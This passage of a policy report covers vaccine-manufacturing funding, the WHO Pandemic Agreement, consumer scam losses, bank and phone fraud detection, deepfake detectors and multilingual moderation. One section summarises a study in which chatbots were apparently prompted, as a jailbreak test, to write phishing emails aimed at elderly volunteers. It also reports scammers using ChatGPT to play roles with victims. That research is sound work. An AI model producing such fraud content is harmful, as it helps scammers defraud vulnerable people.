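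African factories make only about 1% of the vaccines the continent uses. The African Union wants to raise this to 60% by 2040, and Gavi has set aside up to $1.2 billion to help manufacturers. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* reports that the German company BioNTech is building a plant in Rwanda. A local factory is less exposed to another country's export ban, but it needs regular orders between emergencies to stay in business. Oxford's Bundibugyo doses came from India, and in August CEPI said talks about making them in Africa had only just started.

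Funding for much of this work fell sharply in 2025, when the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID. Akande and colleagues report that foreign aid for health dropped by 21% in one year, mostly because American contributions fell by 67%. In 2023, American agencies had provided all of the $8.3 million in publicly recorded spending on Ebola test research.

*The cost of blind spots* argues that USAID's closure weakened outbreak detection around the world. It is harder to tell how much the cuts delayed the discovery of Bundibugyo. The standard test would have missed the virus anyway, but better-funded teams might have sent samples to Kinshasa sooner. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* says that long-standing gaps and too little money for surveillance probably both contributed.

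Earlier spending did help. When the outbreak began, the Uganda Virus Research Institute already had test methods, chemicals and samples from Ebola survivors, partly thanks to CEPI. One of the institute's researchers told CEPI that without them the team would have been "just observing".

### Why rich countries might pay

An outbreak abroad can reach a rich country before anyone has noticed it. In 2026 an aid worker returned to France infected with Bundibugyo virus, according to *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*, though it did not spread more widely there. Better laboratories in the DRC therefore also give France some protection. CEPI estimates that COVID-19 cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost economic output. If better detection abroad cut the yearly chance of such a loss by 0.1 percentage points, it would save the world an average of $13.8 billion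 a year.

Rich countries have acted on this reason much more during emergencies than between them. The European Commission, the US State Department, South Korea and Italy have helped fund CEPI's Bundibugyo vaccines. But WHO and Africa CDC sought $518 million for the wider response, and only $333 million had been paid out by late August. Between outbreaks, each rich country can hope that another will pay for the laboratories, just as companies leave others to pay for curl.

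Rich countries also have a stronger self-interested reason to pay for detection in poorer countries than for vaccines there. A rich country benefits as soon as its neighbours report a new virus, but it may then want to keep the first doses for itself. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Reporting a new virus can also bring penalties. After scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa.

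### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to make this exchange fairer. Countries would quickly share dangerous germs and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they made during a pandemic, at least half of that share free and the rest at affordable prices.

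If the participating factories made a billion vaccine doses a month, WHO would get 200 million of them. Low-income countries have roughly 700 million people, so giving two doses to 40% of them would take about three months if WHO sent those countries its whole share. That would be a large improvement on 2021, but only for countries with the staff and refrigerators to use the doses.

The exchange depends on an unfinished annex about sharing pathogens and benefits, and countries cannot sign the agreement until governments adopt the annex. Governments did not finish it in time for the May 2026 World Health Assembly, WHO's governing meeting. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

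At talks in September, governments still disagreed about what a country must do when it detects a dangerous germ and which laboratories and sequence databases would take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that their positions were moving closer. The databases matter more as design tools improve, because a company that can design a vaccine from a downloaded sequence doesn't need to ask for the virus itself. If database users can stay anonymous, it will be hard to make them share what they produce.

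The United States left WHO in January 2026 and is not part of these negotiations, though its companies could still sign contracts with WHO. If one of the candidate Bundibugyo vaccines succeeds in the next few months, the annex will come too late to govern its first supplies. The DRC's share will then depend on the access terms in CEPI's contracts with the developers and on funding from Gavi and other donors.

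## Protecting individuals from scams and fake media

Someone who answers a fraudulent phone call depends on a phone company, a bank and several websites, and can't bargain with any of them the way a health ministry can bargain over vaccines. Most of the AI that protects individuals runs inside these companies, so a person's protection depends heavily on their phone, bank, country and language.

### An investment scam from first message to last fee

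Fake cryptocurrency investments cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other type of fraud in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Criminal groups based in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficked people to do the work. The table shows how a typical case unfolds.

| Stage | What the scammers do | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Send a text, place an advert or start a chat on a dating app | The phone network can block the text, and the platform can remove the advert or account |
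| Building trust | Move the chat to a private messaging app and introduce an "investment group" | The victim's phone can warn about the conversation |
| First payment | Persuade the victim to buy cryptocurrency and send it to a fake trading site | The bank can hold the payment, and the browser can block the site |
| Larger payments | Show invented profits and offer loans | The bank can question the customer, and relatives may notice |
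| Attempted withdrawal | Demand "taxes" and fees, then disappear | The victim can refuse to pay and report the fraud |

Many messaging apps encrypt conversations so that the company running the app can't read them. The phone has to decrypt the messages to display them, so it is one of the few places where software could spot the second stage.

AI helps scammers most in their conversations with victims. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, three former forced workers said they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions. The FBI says AI also lets scammers hold thousands of conversations at once and make each one look different.

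A voice-clone scam is much faster. A caller imitates a grandchild who has had an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. The network could flag the number, the phone could recognise the pattern of the call and the bank could delay the payment, but each may have only minutes to act. The cheapest defence is to hang up and ring the grandchild, but a frightened grandparent may not think of it.

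Victims can sometimes recover money after sending it. In 2024 an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in 2,651 cases and stopped $469 million of the $651.5 million lost, or 72%, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's report on older consumers (FTC, 2025). These were mostly large losses that victims had reported quickly. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of the scams.

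### Who loses the most money

The FBI received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. This table excludes the roughly one-fifth of complaints that gave no age.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
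| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Losses among people over 60 rose by 59% in a year, while their complaints rose by 37%. But a few large losses account for much of the total. In the FTC's 2024 data, the median loss among people over 60 who lost money was $900, and the 5% of their loss reports that were for more than $100,000 made up 68% of the money lost.

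Older people do not seem easier to fool in general. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* notes that 51% of FTC complaints from people aged 19 or younger involved a loss, compared with 21% from people aged 80 or over. The median loss was $189 in the younger group and $1,650 in the older one. Older people may be more willing to report a scam they avoided, but the Gallup survey, which didn't depend on complaints, found no difference by age in who had been scammed. Some scams are exceptions, such as fake technical support, where the FTC found people over 60 five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money.

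About 22,000 complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams made up 71% of the AI-related losses. Scams that imitated a relative in distress, the best-known use of voice cloning, accounted for just over $5 million. People over 60 suffered 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so the complaints don't suggest that AI fraud falls on them much more heavily than other fraud does.

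The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell that a chatbot wrote the messages. Victims in Gallup's survey said 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake, but that figure also includes only what they noticed.

All these totals miss most fraud. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), and some of those reports also appear in the FBI's total. Gallup's survey implies losses of at least $68 billion. The FTC's estimates for older people alone in 2024 range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, because nobody knows how often people who lose large sums report their losses.

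### Losses compared with income

Blakeley (2026), in *The Rich Have Cyber Bodyguards*, argues that the poor are most at risk from the growing number of cyber attacks. Large companies can pay for security and cover their losses, while "AI-armed scammers" defraud pensioners.

Gallup found that Americans in lower-income households were slightly more likely to have been scammed. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) reports a similar difference by education, with 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree scammed in 2025, compared with 4% of graduates. However, Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025), which analyses another American survey, found victims of all ages and income levels.

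The difference in hardship is clearer. Among scammed households earning less than $80,000 a year, 58% described the loss as a moderate or severe hardship, compared with 46% of all scammed households. The median loss was $500, and the Federal Reserve estimates that 31% of American adults could not cover a larger unexpected expense from savings. Even among households that got all their money back, 38% reported moderate or severe hardship. One woman who waited three days for a refund told Gallup that a wait that long could leave someone without fuel to get to work or food on the table.

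But people with savings lose most of the money. A pensioner can lose $100,000 to a fake investment only if they have that much or can borrow it, and most poor people don't and can't. Blakeley's claim is therefore convincing about hardship, less convincing about the chance of becoming a victim, and wrong about the total amount lost, at least in the United States.

Poorer countries show a similar pattern. The UN Development Programme's *Countering Digital Scams* (2026) reports that victims in rich countries lose more money on average, but developing countries lose a larger share of their economic output. In Pakistan, the average victim lost $139, and losses totalled about $9.3 billion, or 2.5% of output, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistan loses over $9 billion to financial scams annually* (2025). That average loss is roughly 9% of Pakistan's annual output per person. Gallup's average American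 loss of $5,578 is forty times as large in dollars but only about 6% of American output per person.

The Pakistani total of $9.3 billion is hard to believe, however. At $139 per victim, it implies 67 million victims, close to half of all adults in Pakistan. The total comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025), which surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets and found that 23% of them had lost money to a scam within a year.

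The World Bank's Findex survey, which asks about money and phone use around the world, found that scams were much less common. Only 19% of phone owners in low- and middle-income countries had received a scam or extortion message, and few had lost money, according to LHoFT's *Global Findex Database 2025*. The two surveys asked different questions, and Findex would miss a scam that began with an online advert. Gabon, Ghana and Senegal stood out in Findex because many phone owners there received such messages and many sent money, MyJoyOnline reports.

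### Chatbot-written emails and older volunteers

In 2025 Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested whether chatbots could write phishing emails that would fool older people. Reporters used several chatbots to write dozens of emails and picked the nine they thought most convincing. The researchers recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California and sent each one to three emails.

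In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report that 12 of the 108 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. With so few people, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be from 6% to 18%. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. A click alone would not have caused a loss, because a real scammer would still have had to get a password or a payment.

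The test included no phishing emails written by people and no younger adults, so it can't show that AI made the emails more dangerous or that older people are easier to fool. Reuters compared the result with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of test emails. But Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, while the 11% is a share of volunteers, most of whom received more than one email. The volunteers clicked on 12 of 268 emails, or 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's rate.

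In a separate experiment that included human-written emails, an AI tool searched for public information about each of 101 participants and used it to write personal messages (Heiding, 2026). The fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while a control group's emails got 12%. The labour AI saves may matter more than its persuasiveness, because it makes personal scams worthwhile even against people with little money.

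### What phones, networks and banks can detect

Google's Scam Detection checks phone calls for patterns that scammers often use, such as claiming to work for a bank and asking for an urgent transfer. A small AI model on the phone analyses the conversation, so the audio doesn't have to leave the device. If the model detects a likely scam, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning while the user can still hang up.

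Google launched the feature in late 2024 for English-speaking Pixel users in the United States but did not publish an error rate. By late 2025 it had extended the feature to newer Pixels in a few other countries, including Britain and India. In India the feature worked only for calls in English, and users had to turn it on themselves. It therefore did not help Indians who had cheaper phones or who spoke only a language such as Marathi.

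The South Korean phone company KT, which offers a similar service in Korean, reported in 2025 that its detector was just over 90% accurate. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because if one call in a thousand is a scam, a detector that never gives a warning is 99.9% accurate. Customers need separate figures for how many scams a detector misses and how many honest calls it interrupts.

Phone companies can protect people from scam calls without analysing what is said. If one number rings thousands of strangers for a few seconds each, the company can see the pattern in its records, while each person called sees only an unfamiliar number. In 2024 Airtel, one of India's largest phone companies, began using AI to label such calls for its smartphone customers at no extra charge. In 2025 it added a filter that blocks known fraudulent websites, whichever app the link arrived in.

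Airtel turned both on automatically. It later said that, according to government data, the value of fraud losses on its network had fallen by 69% between September 2024 and June 2025. The company has an interest in reporting a large fall, and comparing two months is weak evidence of a trend. Still, this is one of the best signs that AI can protect people who have little money and take no action. A filter costs about the same to build whether it protects a thousand customers or hundreds of millions.

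Banks have a similar advantage. Their software checks the amount, the customer's device, whether the customer has paid this recipient before and how the payment compares with their habits. It can also check the receiving account. A customer may think they are paying a builder, but the bank may see that thirty strangers have paid the same new account that morning and that its owner has withdrawn everything within minutes.

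The bank then has to decide how often to interfere. Suppose it handles a million payments, of which 100 are scams, and its software catches 80 of those. If the software also flags 0.1% of honest payments, staff have about 1,080 payments to check. If it flags 1%, they have more than 10,000, and customers will soon learn to click past the warnings. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra days while they investigate, which gives staff time to reach a customer whom a scammer has coached to ignore warnings.

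Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of the Reuters test emails, had earlier given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed a delivery fee. His bank blocked the $200 charge. Gan didn't have to recognise the scam or install anything, but somebody without a bank card, or with a bank that had worse software, might have lost the money.

Training can also work, even on basic phones, though unlike a filter it protects only the people who take part. In Uganda, people played an interactive game about fraud through recorded voice messages, and fewer of them later fell for scams, according to MyJoyOnline.

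### Making banks and phone companies pay

Banks that refund scammed customers have a financial reason to prevent scams. In the United States, banks generally have to refund payments a thief makes from a customer's account, but not payments the customer is tricked into making. Britain and Singapore have tried to move more of the losses onto companies.

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. This gives the receiving firm a reason to close accounts that criminals use, which it had little incentive to do when the loss fell on another firm's customer. Firms normally have five working days to pay. They can refuse if a customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

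In the rule's first nine months, firms returned about £112 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases it covered, according to Britain's payments regulator. In 2023, when refunds were mostly voluntary, victims of transfer scams got back 62% of their losses. The figures aren't fully comparable because the newer one excludes cases outside the rule.

The rule has done less to reduce fraud itself. UK Finance, which represents the banks, reported that losses to transfer scams rose by 12% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, although the number of cases fell by 8%. Most of these scams begin on websites and social media, whose owners don't have to contribute to the refunds.

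Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, covers phone companies as well as banks but applies to far fewer scams. It applies when a criminal impersonates a real organisation, gets a customer's login through a fake website and takes the money. The bank pays if it failed to carry out set duties, such as sending instant alerts and delaying risky transactions for 12 hours after someone sets up a new login device. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter fraudulent texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

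Reported scam losses in Singapore fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million. The framework can account for only part of that fall, because it doesn't cover scams in which victims transfer the money themselves, and most scams in Singapore are of this kind. Singapore also has a free app that checks suspicious calls and messages, and a police centre that works with banks to freeze accounts.

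The British rule helps more victims, while Singapore's gives companies a clearer list of precautions to take. Neither would do much for the victim in the investment scam above. British banks don't have to refund a transfer to a cryptocurrency account that the victim controls, even if the victim then sends the cryptocurrency to a criminal. British firms may also deduct up to £100 from each claim, unless the customer is vulnerable. Someone who loses £80 could get nothing back, which can be serious for a person with no savings.

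### How deepfake detectors work, and where they fail

Most deepfake detectors are AI models trained on large collections of real and fake recordings. In video, they may detect a blurred edge where software has placed one face over another, or lips that don't quite match the sound. In audio, they check for unnatural pauses and faint patterns left by voice-generating software.

Much of this evidence is in details that people can't see or hear, and compression removes those details. Messaging apps compress a video when someone sends it, and may compress it again each time someone forwards it. Rössler and colleagues measured the effect in 2019 with a set of manipulated videos called FaceForensics++. Their best detector correctly classified 99% of the uncompressed videos but only 81% of the heavily compressed ones, where guessing would have got about half right.

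Detectors also struggle with material unlike their training data. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test published in 2025, used media that had circulated online in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts. The fakes were also newer and more varied than those in older tests, so language was only one of several possible causes of the lower scores.

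A deepfake detector's accuracy can also depend on the race of the person shown. In 2021 Trinh and Liu tested three popular detectors and found that error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between racial groups. Training videos had mostly shown white faces. Similarly, a detector trained mostly on English recorded in quiet rooms can mistake an unfamiliar accent, street noise or the noise of a cheap microphone for a sign of tampering.

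WITNESS, a human rights organisation that trains people to use video as evidence, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects fact-checkers with forensic experts they couldn't otherwise reach. In 2023 a politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu said that two leaked recordings of him were fakes. The experts could not reach a firm conclusion about the first, a short and noisy clip in Tamil, but agreed that the second was genuine. A wrong answer from a detector could have helped the politician dismiss a real recording.

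WITNESS turned this experience into its TRIED benchmark, published in 2025. TRIED is a list of standards rather than a set of test files, so it doesn't rank detectors by score. The standards cover whether a tool works on compressed and poor-quality recordings, whether it works for different languages and groups of people, and whether a local journalist can afford it and understand its results. A result such as "73% likely to be fake" is of little use to an editor who can't find out what it was based on or whether the detector has been tested on Tamil.

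Even a perfect deepfake detector would only partly protect ordinary people, because many scams use real photographs and others are just text messages that claim to come from a bank.

### Moderation in languages with little training data

Social media companies use AI to find fraudulent adverts, incitement and false claims among billions of posts. The AI usually works best in languages with plenty of text to train on and enough staff to label examples. Documents leaked from Facebook in 2021 showed that the company had devoted 87% of its budget for classifying misinformation to the United States, where fewer than 10% of its daily users lived. Facebook replied that the figure excluded its third-party fact-checkers, many of whom worked in other countries.

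People also write in ways that software may not have been trained to handle. Tamil speakers, for example, often type Tamil words in Latin letters and mix them with English, so a model trained on Tamil newspapers may miss a threat or a scam. Warnings in the Latin alphabet can also fail because some people can't read it. In South Asia, women are less likely than men to be able to read a text message in that alphabet, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list*.

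Newer models have narrowed this gap. A model trained on many languages can apply much of what it has learned about threats in English to Bengali, even with few labelled Bengali examples. OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024 and offers it free to software developers. The company reported a 42% improvement over the old model across 40 languages, and 70% in languages with little training data, such as Khmer and Swati. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a large improvement on a very poor starting point can still leave many mistakes.

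Platforms have meanwhile cut back on moderation. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and stop using automated systems to search for less serious violations of its rules. It kept paying fact-checkers in other countries for the time being. A few months later Meta reported that it had halved the number of posts it wrongly removed in the United States. It also reported small increases in bullying and violent content on Facebook, with violent content rising from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. Because these figures are averages for the whole platform, a much larger rise among posts in a language with few users would barely affect them.

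Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with notes that users write and rate, a system that X already used. A note normally appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, which requires enough active volunteers. A language with few volunteers may have nobody to write a note, let alone opposing groups to approve it.

AI could help by translating existing fact-checks, since current models can match a rumour in Swahili with a fact-check in English. This is useful for rumours that circulate in many countries, such as a false cure or a fake celebrity investment. If the rumour is about a local bank or a village clinic, somebody still has to phone the bank or visit the clinic before there is a fact-check to translate.
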